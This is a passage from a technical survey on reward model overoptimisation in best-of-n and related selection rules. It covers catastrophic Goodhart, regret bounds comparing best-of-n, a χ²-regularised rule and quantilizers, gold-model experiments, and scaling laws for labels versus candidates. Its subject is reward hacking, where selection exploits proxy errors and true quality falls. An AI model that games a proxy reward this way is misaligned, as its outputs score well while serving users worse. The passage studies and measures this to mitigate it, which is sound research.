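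Gui and colleagues generalize this to true values on a continuous scale. If errors are normal but their spread varies with the true value, best-of-n ends up, as n grows, at the true value with the widest errors. In simulations where the worst candidates had the widest errors, the true value of the selected candidate peaked and then fell in four of six settings, and in the worst of these it ended below random choice. In one of those four settings, the score ranked 83% of pairs correctly, so good accuracy on ordinary comparisons doesn't guarantee that more selection will keep helping.

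Selection can stop helping even if the errors average zero at every level of true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example with standard normal true values, in which candidates between −1 and 1 have normal errors with variance 4 and all others are scored exactly. Nearly all the highest scores then belong to candidates in this middle range with large positive errors. The paper says the average true value of the top scorers approaches 0, but it should approach 1, because candidates near the top of the range need smaller errors to reach any given high score. Either way, the average levels off, whereas it would grow without limit if the normal errors were independent of true value.

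### How often the curve can turn

All the curves so far either rise throughout or rise and then fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* offers a theorem to explain why. It makes three assumptions:

- Raising the setting (such as n) always shifts probability from lower proxy scores to higher ones, in the sense that the odds of any higher score against any lower one go up.
- At any setting, a small increase raises the logarithm of a candidate's probability by more, the higher its score.
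- The true value is bounded.

The paper concludes that, as selection increases, expected true value either moves in one direction or reverses exactly once. Best-of-n meets the first two assumptions. So does best-of-Poisson, a variant the paper introduces, in which the number of candidates is one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution.

This conclusion is too strong. Suppose that 50% of a program's drafts are poor (true value 2), 49% are good (8), 0.99% are nonsense (0) and 0.01% are brilliant (10), and that the grader ranks them in that order from lowest to highest. Every assumption holds, but the true value under best-of-n changes direction twice. It rises from 4.9 at n = 1 to 7.4 at n = 6, falls to about 0.5 near n = 450, and then climbs towards 10.

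The gap is in the proof, which expresses the slope of the curve as an average of the true value times a weight, then applies a classical theorem about how often such an average can change sign. The theorem requires the quantity being averaged to stay fixed as the setting changes, but here the weight changes with the setting.

Gui and colleagues prove a version that does hold for best-of-n. The true value under best-of-n has no more turning points as n increases than v has as u increases. An extra draw moves the winner from below quantile u to above it with probability uⁿ(1 − u), since the first n draws must all fall below u and the new one above it. The gain from the extra draw is the sum of the changes in v, each weighted by this probability. The weights are largest at u = n/(n+1), so the gain depends mostly on whether v is rising or falling near the top 1/n of scores. Averaging the changes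 in v with these weights can remove turning points but can't add any.

In practice, if v rises to a single peak and then falls, a designer can stop at the first n where one more draw doesn't help, because no later draw will help either. In the example with brilliant drafts, v turns twice, and stopping at n = 6 would miss the second rise. (Most designers would want to miss it, since best-of-n has to pass through thousands of settings that mostly return nonsense.)

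For soft best-of-n with n fixed, the true value may peak at an intermediate temperature. Lowering the temperature slightly helps if, among the candidates the rule is choosing from, higher scores still go with higher true values on average. The paper's list of rules that meet its assumptions doesn't include soft best-of-n, but HedgeTune, its method for choosing a setting, also covers that rule.

### Which case real reward models resemble

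The most direct evidence comes from measuring v among the top-scoring candidates. A designer can draw many candidates, score them and have somebody check the quality of the best-scoring ones. If v drops as the scores rise, a flaw or a badly behaved error is already affecting the selection.

Failing that, one can take candidates known to be bad and plot the logarithm of the share that exceed each score. The line gets steeper if the error is normal, stays straight if its tail is exponential, and flattens out if its tail is heavy. It also matters whether the scores of bad candidates are more spread out than those of good ones.

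The overall distribution of scores is a much weaker guide. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates the shape of the distribution's upper tail for each prompt with the Hill estimator, a standard statistic calculated from the largest few values in a sample. This needs no human labels, but a long upper tail might consist of excellent answers, terrible ones, or both. When Gui and colleagues tried to predict where a limit on n would help, the spread of the top scores did no better than chance. A measure based on checked answers was right nearly every time, as was ordinary accuracy on pairs of answers, despite the latter's failures in simulation.

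The measurements so far give a mixed picture:

- **Tail shape.** Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models in 2024. Scores for one model's responses to ordinary generated text looked roughly normal, although the same model's scores for random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores, and found only very improbable ones. Returning the best of these 1% of the time would cost about 13 nats and raise the average score by about 0.02, so there was no cheap route of the kind that heavy tails allow.
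- **Spread of right and wrong answers.** Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 responses to each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model, using six recent reward models. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers often had more variable ones, with one 4-billion-parameter model as the main exception.
- **Quality at the top.** Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of responses by score were at least as likely to be correct as the average response. The six exceptions were all in programming.

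Light-tailed scores are evidence against catastrophic Goodhart, but not against overoptimisation in general. Gao and colleagues had already seen quality fall under hard selection, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality. The spreads that Yano and colleagues measured fit that explanation. They are also compatible with the mostly good results at the top of 32 responses, because a small difference in spread may not matter until n is in the thousands. A sample of 32 per prompt also can't isolate a flaw confined to the top thousandth of scores. In the earlier example, such a flaw was enough to make best-of-1,000 worse than returning the first draft.

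## Regret bounds: is best-of-n the right rule?

A designer may know a score's average error on ordinary responses but be unable to inspect the top thousandth of scores. Regret bounds show how much selection the designer can justify from that average alone, and whether another rule could guarantee more than best-of-n with the same information.

### Regret and coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, fix a single prompt and let an algorithm draw responses from the base policy. The algorithm receives each response's proxy score and its probability under the base policy, but never its true value. The number of draws, n, measures how much computation the algorithm uses. They call this the sample-and-evaluate framework, which covers best-of-n, soft best-of-n and the quantilizer.

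*Regret* is the average true value of a better policy, called the comparator, minus the average true value of what the algorithm returns. The comparator can be any policy worth matching, such as one that always answers correctly. No algorithm can match it by sampling if the base policy almost never produces the responses the comparator tends to give, so every bound includes a measure of *coverage*. Huang and colleagues use a coefficient C, which is the probability of a response under the comparator divided by its probability under the base policy, averaged over the comparator's responses. A large C means poor coverage. If the base policy answers correctly 5% of the time and the comparator draws only from those correct answers, each becomes 20 times as likely, so C is 20.

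Uniform coverage is a stricter measure that uses the comparator's largest density ratio instead of the average. Both are 20 in this example, but they can differ greatly. Suppose a comparator copies the base policy 99% of the time and otherwise returns one excellent response, which the base policy produces once in 10,000 draws. Its average ratio is 2, and its largest is 101.

### When the goal is average true value

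Huang and colleagues measure the score's accuracy by its mean squared error under the base policy. Here, ε is the square root of that error, and scores and true values range from 0 to 1.

If all such errors fall in the top 1/n of scores, each can be as large as ε√n. A quantilizer with q = 1/n returns only these responses, so it loses ε√n on average. Best-of-n returns one of them about 63% of the time when n is large. With ε = 0.01 and n = 100, the quantilizer loses 0.1 on average and best-of-100 loses about 0.063. Neither rule can lose more than ε√n on average, however the errors are arranged, because a rule's average error is at most ε times the square root of its density ratio averaged over the responses it returns, and that average is at most n for both rules.

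Taylor's bound grows in proportion to 1/q, whereas this one grows only with the square root of n. They differ because they assume the designer knows different things about the error. A limit on the average error lets the imaginary opponent place an enormous error on a sufficiently rare response, but a limit on the average *squared* error restricts large errors much more tightly.

For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues prove that, once n is large enough relative to C, and up to a constant factor,

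regret ≤ C × log(1/ε)/n + ε√n.

The first term is the loss from good responses that best-of-n fails to find. At most a fraction C/n of the comparator's responses have a density ratio above n, and n draws are enough to imitate most of the rest. The second term is the harm from errors. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the two terms balance at n = (C/ε)^(2/3), where the regret is about (Cε²)^(1/3).

They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a regret below ¼ε√C, however many responses it draws (for C of at least 16). When ε is small, this limit is far below the upper bound proved for best-of-n. A better proof for best-of-n wouldn't close the gap, since for every n its regret is at least about ε^(2/3) on some problem with good coverage. Best-of-n has only one setting, and raising n finds rarer good responses but also lets the rule depart further from the base policy.

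The gap disappears if uniform coverage is good, meaning that the comparator's largest density ratio, B, is small. About B log(1/ε) draws then reduce the regret to roughly ε√B, up to a logarithmic factor, which is the best possible dependence on ε. But if the comparator reweights the base policy by the exponential of a score, B can be exponentially large even when C is small.

### The χ²-regularised rule

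Huang and colleagues propose another rule, InferenceTimePessimism, which separates the two jobs. It has a setting β for caution as well as the number of draws:

1. Draw n responses from the base policy and score them.
2. Find the cut-off h at which the quantities (score − h)/β average 1 across the batch, counting negative ones as zero.
3. Draw fresh responses one at a time. Accept each with probability (score − h)/(1 − h), or never if its score is below h.
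4. Return the first accepted response. If the rule rejects n in a row, draw one more and return that.

With evenly spread scores and β = 0.02, the cut-off is 0.8. The rule never accepts a response scoring 0.7, accepts one scoring 0.9 half the time, and always accepts one scoring 1. Above the cut-off, the density ratio rises linearly to 10, whereas a quantilizer's ratio jumps to its maximum at the cut-off and stays there.

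With enough draws, the rule comes close to the policy that maximises the expected score minus β times the χ² divergence from the base policy. With the scaling used here, that divergence is half the policy's average density ratio, minus a half. The reason for this penalty is similar to the reasoning behind Taylor's bound. For any policy with average density ratio A,

true value ≥ expected score − ε√A ≥ expected score − βA/2 − ε²/(2β).

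Apart from a constant, the right-hand side is exactly what the χ² policy maximises. Its true value is therefore at least as high as the right-hand side for the comparator, whose expected score is at most ε√C below its true value. Adding up the losses gives

regret ≤ ε√C + βC/2 + ε²/(2β).

Setting β = ε/√C makes this 2ε√C, which is within a factor of eight of the limit for any algorithm. The table shows how the two rules' guarantees scale when C = 4, leaving out constants and logarithms.

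| Error ε | Draws, best-of-n | Regret, best-of-n | Draws, χ² rule | Regret, χ² rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 0.34 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 54 | 0.07 | 200 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 252 | 0.016 | 2,000 | 0.002 |

The χ² rule needs more draws, but some of the increase is unavoidable. Any algorithm that reaches the best rate needs at least about 1/ε draws in the worst case.

Once n is large enough for a given β, the guarantee does not weaken as n grows. The actual result can still get worse, because it may start out better than the guarantee and then fall towards it. Choosing the ideal β also requires knowing ε and C, which a designer usually doesn't know. Best-of-n has the same difficulty, and in the worst case it doesn't achieve the best rate even when the designer knows both.

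Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the tilted policy can fail to achieve this guarantee at any temperature. The number of draws needed to sample from it by accepting and rejecting responses can also grow exponentially as the temperature falls, while the χ² rule needs only about 1/β draws.

### When the goal is win rate

A year later, Block, who co-wrote that paper, took a more favourable view of best-of-n in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). The new paper changes the goal to the win rate against a fresh draw from the base policy, judged by true value, and now defines regret as the comparator's win rate minus the algorithm's.

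Sriraman and Block argue that squared error is an odd measure for a reward model trained on comparisons. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not the response that best-of-n picks. If people only ever say which of two responses they prefer, it isn't clear that a true numerical value exists. Sriraman and Block therefore use the *pairwise error*, here called d, which is the average disagreement between the score's ranking and the true ranking over pairs of responses drawn from the base policy. A pair counts as 1 if the two rankings are reversed, ½ if only one of them is a tie, and 0 otherwise.

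They also measure coverage differently, by the comparator's *excess mass* at a cap M, which is the probability removed when every density ratio above M is cut down to M. For example, a comparator that draws only from the best 1% of responses has a density ratio of 100 on each. Its excess mass is 0.9 at M = 10, 0.5 at M = 50 and zero at M = 100.

Their bound for best-of-n, up to a constant factor, is

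regret ≤ n × d × log(1/d) + excess mass at M = n/log(1/d).

The first term is Taylor's cost bound in another form. Define a response's cost as the probability that the score and the truth disagree on how it compares with a fresh draw from the base policy. This cost averages d under the base policy. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as the base policy does, so its average cost is at most nd.

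The second term comes from comparing best-of-n with an imitation of the comparator:

1. Cut the comparator's density ratios down to M and spread the lost probability over other responses. This lowers its win rate by at most the excess mass.
2. Imitate the capped comparator by drawing n responses and accepting or rejecting each one. The chance of accepting none is about e^(−n/M), which equals d at the chosen M.
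3. Give best-of-n the same n responses. It picks the one with the highest score, so on the proxy it does at least as well as the imitation.

Sriraman and Block then prove that, in the worst case, every algorithm's regret is at least a constant times the smallest value of Md + excess mass at M, over all caps M. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n matches this up to a logarithm. In the example behind the proof, every response gets the same score, so the score can't help find the small set of good responses that the comparator favours. No rule can therefore have a much better guarantee based on d and coverage alone, but another rule might still do better than best-of-n for a particular reward model.

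The sum can also be used to choose how hard to select. For the comparator that draws from the best 1%, raising M by 1 removes 0.01 of excess mass and adds d to the error term. If d is below 0.01, the sum is smallest at M = 100, where it equals 100d. If d is above 0.01, the sum never falls below 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. In general, the best cap is the M at which responses with ratios above M have a total base probability of d. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover good responses that are rarer than the score's error rate.

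An algorithm can still need many draws even with a perfect score. If only 1% of responses are good and the comparator always returns one of them, the algorithm needs about 390 draws to reduce its regret to 0.01.

### A quantilizer under another name

Tuning n protects best-of-n, but raising n beyond the tuned value still does harm. Sriraman and Block therefore look for a rule that can use any number of draws safely. They start from the policy that maximises expected score minus a penalty equal to the policy's excess mass at M times the highest possible score. Moving probability above the cap never gains more than the penalty, so the best policy stays within the cap. As in Taylor's proof, it then puts as much probability as it can on the highest scores, which means drawing at random from the top 1/M of the base policy.

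By definition, this is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. Sriraman and Block published the result at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory, apparently without connecting it to the earlier work. The preprint's 35 references include nothing by Taylor and nothing else about quantilizers.

To sample from it, they use the usual batch approximation, picking at random from the top n/M of n responses (rounded up). Up to a constant factor,

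regret ≤ excess mass at M + M × d + 1/n.

Here n appears only in a term that shrinks as n grows. Each response in the batch has at most an M/n chance of being returned, and a response has n chances to be in the batch, so no density ratio exceeds M however large n becomes. A larger batch only locates the cut-off more accurately. With M = 10, a batch of 10 gives ordinary best-of-10, which wins 90.9% of the time on the proxy. A batch of 100 raises the win rate to 94.6%, and larger batches approach 95%. Best-of-1,000 would win 99.9% of the time on the proxy, but it could make a bad response nearly 1,000 times as likely as in a single draw.

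Sriraman and Block say their rule provably eliminates reward hacking. It does eliminate the harm from increasing n, but it can still do harm if M is too large. In the summary example, a quantilizer with q = 1/50 does worse than the base policy, and a bigger batch would not help. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that M needs tuning, and they expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice where performance doesn't need to hold up as n grows.

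They also prove that the χ² rule's win-rate regret can exceed this quantilizer's by any factor, even with the best β. The rule's weights depend on the gaps between scores. A low pairwise error means that the order is mostly right, but it doesn't limit the gaps.

### Why the two papers disagree

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Average true value | Win rate against the base policy |
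| Error measure | Mean squared error | Pairwise disagreement |
| Harm from errors under best-of-n | Up to ε√n | Up to n × d |
| Best-of-n with the best n | Can fall well short of the limit | Within a logarithm of the limit |
| Rule whose guarantee survives large n | χ² rule | Quantilizer |

Both sets of theorems can be true. The first paper's examples where best-of-n fails contain rare responses of very high true value. Missing them greatly lowers the average true value but hardly affects the win rate, since a brilliant response and a fairly good one both beat a typical draw. Sriraman and Block also prove that if true values have no upper limit, the pairwise error and the excess mass can both approach zero while the regret in average true value is as large as you like. Which paper to follow therefore depends on the task.

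On correctness tasks, where every answer is either right or wrong, the win rate is ½ plus half the gain in accuracy over the base policy, so maximizing accuracy also maximizes the win rate. The natural comparator draws only right answers, in proportion to their base probabilities, so its average and largest density ratios are equal. Huang and colleagues' stronger bound then applies, and a tuned best-of-n is close to optimal. They suspect this is why the χ² rule often had no significant advantage in their experiments.

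The pairwise bound handles ties badly in these tasks. Two right answers are equally good, but a reward model almost never gives them exactly the same score, and each such pair adds ½ to the disagreement. Even a reward model that ranks every right answer above every wrong one has a pairwise error of at least ¼, so the error term nd reaches 1 by n = 4. Squared error avoids this problem. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so a designer can apply Huang and colleagues' bound to any rescaled version of the score that keeps the order. If the ranking is perfect, rescaling can move the scores of right answers towards 1 and those of wrong answers towards 0, which makes ε as small as required. Being able to rescale the score also weakens the objection that squared error depends on the scale.

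In open-ended chat, people can usually say which answer they prefer but not by how much, so win rate is the more natural goal. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers disagreed with the researchers on 23% of comparisons. Some of that is noise in the human judgements, but a score with d = 0.23 would have an error term above 1 at n = 5. For the errors to lower best-of-16's win rate by no more than 10 percentage points in the worst case, d would have to be about 0.006. The theorem helps explain how n should grow as reward models improve, but it can't justify the values of n that people use now.

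Many chat evaluations compare answers with those of a strong outside model such as GPT-4, rather than with those of the base policy. Sriraman and Block extend their bounds to this case by multiplying the error term by the outside model's largest density ratio relative to the base policy. For long answers from a very different model, that ratio could be enormous.

**Rare severe harm.** Win rate is a poor goal when some failures are much worse than others, because it counts every loss the same. Suppose one response in 2,000 has a flaw that puts it at the top of the ranking, while the score ranks all the others correctly and their true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The pairwise error is about 0.001 however bad the flaw is. A quantilizer with q = 0.032 has the highest true win rate, 96.9%, and returns a flawed response 1.6% of the time.

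| True value of a flawed response | Average true value at q = 0.032 | Best q for average true value | Average true value at that q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.032 | 0.97 |
| −100 | −0.6 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| −1,000 | −15 | 1 | 0.00 |

The win rate is the same in every row, and so is the q that maximises it, but the best q for average true value rises from row to row until it is best not to select. Taylor's formula q = √(2k) gives almost exactly the settings in the third column, because k includes the size of the harm. Mean squared error also depends on the size of the harm. In the last row ε is about 22, on a scale where ordinary responses differ by at most 1, so anyone following the bound would not select at all. As before, k and ε are hard to estimate because the tests may contain no flawed response.

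### Regret of soft best-of-n

Aminian and colleagues compare soft best-of-n with a demanding comparator that always returns a response of the highest possible true value. Write C_t for 1 divided by the base probability of these truly best responses, and C_p for the same quantity for the responses with the highest *proxy* score. At temperature λ, and with scores between 0 and 1, their bound is

regret ≤ E × (√C_p + √C_t) + √(2 log(1 + (C_p − 1)/n)) + λ log C_t.

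The error E is close to the root-mean-square error at high temperatures and rises to the largest error on any response as the temperature λ approaches zero. The second term is the regret from having only n draws, and the third is the regret from choosing at random when a better response is available.

If the score is perfect, E is zero and the bound is smallest at λ = 0, which is ordinary best-of-n. With an imperfect score, raising the temperature reduces the first term and increases the third, so an intermediate temperature may give the smallest bound. But a smaller upper bound doesn't prove that soft best-of-n has lower regret.

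No term in this bound grows with n, unlike the ε√n term in Huang and colleagues' bound, and Aminian and colleagues count this as an advantage. The two results are compatible because a response's probability can't exceed 1, so best-of-n's density ratios stop growing, at C_p, when it nearly always returns the top-scoring response. But C_p can be huge for language models. If the top-scoring response has a base probability of one in a million, √C_p is 1,000, so E must be below 0.001 for the first term to be informative. Getting the second term below 0.1 would take about 200 million draws. If the truly best response is equally rare, the third term is below 0.1 only at temperatures under about 0.007.

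A small experiment by Aminian and colleagues gives more practical support for softening. They generated answers with a 1-billion-parameter model, using prompts designed to expose unsafe behaviour, and had another language model judge the answers. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced the fall.

### Letting the scores choose the rule

The tilted policy, which soft best-of-n approximates, increases a response's weight exponentially with its score, while the χ² rule increases it linearly. *Best-of-Tails* selects a rule between the two for each prompt. In its regret bound, three quantities depend on the rule: the error from a limited number of draws, the gain in average proxy score, and ε times the square root of the rule's average density ratio. Steeper weights increase the gain but also the average density ratio, and the distribution of scores near the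 maximum affects which increases more.

The paper models that distribution with one number, κ. With scores between 0 and 1, the share of responses within x of the maximum is x^(1/κ). Only 1% of responses score above 0.9 at κ = 0.5, compared with 63% at κ = 5. *Best-of-Tails* describes a large κ as a heavy tail, but this has little to do with the unbounded heavy tails behind catastrophic Goodhart, since no score here can exceed 1. The paper concludes that exponential weights, or even plain best-of-n, suit a small κ, and that the more cautious straight line suits a large one.

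A simple calculation helps to explain this. The average response scores 1/(1 + κ) below the maximum, so selection can raise the average score by up to 0.67 when κ = 0.5 but only by 0.17 when κ = 5. If scores already bunch near the top, there is little left to gain, and a modest error in the score can easily outweigh it. (The paper's introduction says instead that heavy tails leave substantial room for exploration, which is hard to reconcile with this model.)

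The method estimates κ from the sampled scores with the Hill estimator, then uses the estimate to choose a penalty from the Tsallis divergences, a family that includes the KL and χ² divergences. With a penalty halfway between those two, the weights grow roughly as the square of the score. The paper reports that the method outperforms fixed rules, including best-of-n, soft best-of-n and the χ² rule, on mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tests with several base policies and reward models.

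These results support adapting the rule to the prompt. But κ is computed entirely from proxy scores, so it contains no direct information about ε. The method would select equally hard on two prompts with identical score distributions, even if the reward model were badly wrong on one of them.

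## Experiments with a simulated true reward

When a large reward model replaces human judges, researchers can test many values of n and several proxies, and so find where harder selection starts to lower the simulated true reward.

### The gold-model design

The large model is the *gold reward model*, and the experiment treats its scores as the true value. There are three steps:

1. Draw pairs of responses from the base policy, and label the one with the higher gold score as the better of the two.
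2. Train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on these labels.
3. On new prompts, select responses by best-of-n with the proxy, and look up their gold scores.

A single pool of responses is enough to test best-of-n for every n smaller than the pool. A pool of four, for example, contains six pairs. Best-of-2 picks the response with the highest proxy score in three of them, the second-highest in two and the third-highest in one. Weighting their gold scores by 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6 gives a less noisy estimate for best-of-2 than a few random draws would.

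Gao and colleagues introduced the design in 2022. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system for following instructions. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. In the main comparison, they trained each proxy on 90,000 labelled pairs, and the base policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on human demonstrations. They shifted and rescaled the gold scores so that the base policy's average score was 0 and the standard deviation was 1.

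### The curve for best-of-n

As n increased, the average gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula describes the curve. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, then for best-of-n

gold score = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants for a given proxy. The first sets how fast the gold score rises at the start, and the second how soon it turns down. They chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then ran a new experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well.

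The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the value of d at which the maximum occurs. The gold score returns to the base policy's average at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

Gao and colleagues plot α and β but don't list their values, so the numbers here are only illustrative. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 nats. Solving log n − (n−1)/n = 4 gives n ≈ 147.

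| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is very broad, because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Any n from about 17 to 2,800 gets within 10% of the best score. The best n is hard to estimate precisely. If β were 0.20 instead of 0.25, the best n would be about 1,400 instead of 147, but using 147 would still lose only 4% of the possible gain.

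The formula can't hold for every n. Its value falls without limit as n grows, but the average gold score can't drop below the score of the worst response the base policy produces.

It also describes an average over many prompts, and single prompts can look quite different. One example in the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with answers selected by a 12-million-parameter proxy. In one sample, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, the selected answer was about a tornado and scored −0.34. Best-of-3,000 returned a bore hole, which scored 0.27, and best-of-30,000 returned a pothole, which scored 0.55.

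### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues also trained the policy by reinforcement learning against the same proxies. The gold score again rose and fell, but a different formula fitted better:

gold score = d(α − β log d).

The peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the base policy.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold score and to go past it. Each training step changes the policy that the previous step produced, so the changes accumulate, while best-of-n only picks among samples from the base policy. A KL divergence of 10 nats is therefore a lot of selection for best-of-n but not for reinforcement learning, and a KL limit measured on one method can't be applied to the other. The two methods look more alike when the gold score is plotted against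 the proxy score. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between the two scores but reaches a higher peak gold score.

The difference between the two formulas may not mean much. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. They used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted their results well, but a quadratic in d, the form used for best-of-n, had a similar error.

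**KL penalties.** In Gao and colleagues' runs, adding the usual penalty on KL divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. At any given distance from the base policy, the penalised models had higher proxy scores than the unpenalised models, but no higher gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

**Fresh labels.** They also used the formula to predict what would happen if developers retrained the reward model on new labels during training. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, the rounds add up to

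d(α − β log d + β log k),

which is βd log k more than a single round would give. They did not test this prediction.

### Proxy size, data and policy size

Larger proxies did better. Both constants in the best-of-n formula changed smoothly with proxy size, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. β fell as proxy size increased, so the harm from hard selection grew more slowly. Gao and colleagues think β mostly reflects the proxy's less reliable scores on responses unlike those it was trained on.

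More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Four passes over a small dataset gave the same gold score as one pass, while a single pass over four times as much data gave a substantially higher one. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two proxies with equal accuracy on held-out comparisons can withstand equally hard selection, whatever their sizes.

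The experiments used only two sizes of base policy, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from selection because its responses were better to begin with. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same, so the stronger policy did not find the proxy's weaknesses noticeably sooner.

The experiments produced no simple formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data, so a designer can't use the results to work out how much harder to select after buying more labels.

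### How much selection the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, address that question. They begin with a simplified model:

- Every possible response has a true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
- Each response is a suitable answer to a new prompt with probability p. A higher p means that comparisons made for some prompts are more useful for others.
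- The training data consists of M comparisons between pairs of responses, which the designer chooses without knowing the rewards or the future prompts.
- The base policy has no information about the rewards, and the selected policy may be at most K nats away from it.

They prove that no policy can then raise the average true reward by more than

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof sets one limit for each resource, and the smaller of the two applies:

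1. **Selection.** When rewards are normal, moving K nats away from the base policy raises their average by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. The best choice is t = √(2K)/σ, which gives a limit of σ√(2K).
2. **Data.** M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit a given new prompt. The data contains no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected maximum of about 2pM normal draws, which is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

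The first limit is proportional to d, like the rising part of Gao and colleagues' curve. If the rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1, this limit means α can't exceed √2, or about 1.41, even with a perfect proxy.

Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to the bound. Their method compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which uses up the M comparisons and reveals the full ranking. For a new prompt, it draws about e^K of the suitable responses at random and returns the highest-ranked, which is best-of-n without repeats. Its gain approaches σ√(2 × min{K, log(p√(2M))}) when both resources are large. Since the logarithm of √M is half that of M, the gain is eventually within a factor of √2 of the bound. The result also holds for noisy labels if responses are ranked by the share of their comparisons they win.

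In this model, selecting too hard is wasteful but can't lower the expected true reward, because the proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of each reward given the data. The theory thus explains why the expected true reward stops rising. For it to fall, the proxy must be a worse estimate than the data allow, as may be the case for trained reward models.

### Testing the new law

The theory predicts that the best achievable gain grows as √(log M) when selection is tuned well enough that data is the limiting resource. Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The base policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts that users had sent to chatbots. Pairing these responses gave 300,000 comparisons.

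They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For testing, they drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, over a million in all, and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192. They then fitted four curves to these peaks, each with two free constants. For the smallest proxy, the fits were as follows, where an R² of 1 would be a perfect fit:

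| Form of growth | R² with exact labels | R² with noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but it distinguishes much less clearly between √(log M) and log M. With exact labels, a statistical test favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies but found no difference for the smallest. With noise that changed about a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. Replacing best-of-n with the tilted policy gave nearly the same results.

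The choice between these two forms makes little practical difference at this scale. Collecting ten times as many comparisons, 3 million instead of 300,000, would bring a modest improvement, equal to about 30% of the improvement seen between 600 and 300,000 if √(log M) is right, and about 37% if log M is right.

Gao and colleagues' formula describes how the gold score changes as selection on a single proxy gets harder, while Aouad and colleagues' newer law predicts how the height of the peak changes as the proxies' training data grows. Aouad and colleagues do not compare the two.

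The researchers always used 300 comparisons per prompt and enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, so the smallest dataset covered just two prompts. The improvement from larger datasets may come partly from the greater variety of prompts, and collecting more comparisons for the same prompts might help less. The researchers also used the gold model to find the best n for each proxy, so the peaks show what a designer could achieve by tuning n perfectly. The law has not been tested on human preferences.

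### Labels or candidates?

According to the theory, adding candidates or labels helps only when that resource is the limiting one. If K is well below log(pM), the data can support more selection, and a designer should draw more candidates. If K is above log(pM), extra candidates are wasted or harmful, and the money should go on labels. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is close to log n − 1, keeping K in line with log(pM) means raising n in proportion to M, so doubling the labels would justify at most about twice as many candidates.

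The two costs also fall at different times. A designer pays for a comparison once, but has to generate n candidates for every request.

The theory is much less useful for choosing n. With p = 0.1 and M = 10,000, the upper bound stops rising at 7.6 nats, which corresponds to best-of-n with n at about 5,400. The construction that comes close to the bound stops improving at about 2.6 nats, or n = 37. The bound and the construction are therefore close in reward but give very different values of n, and nobody knows p for a real set of prompts. The theory also assumes normal rewards, whereas gold scores for all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined were skewed towards low values.

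### Combining several proxies

Another way to use the same labels is to train several reward models on them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tests groups of five models that differ only in their random starting values and the order of the training data. It compares combining their scores by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

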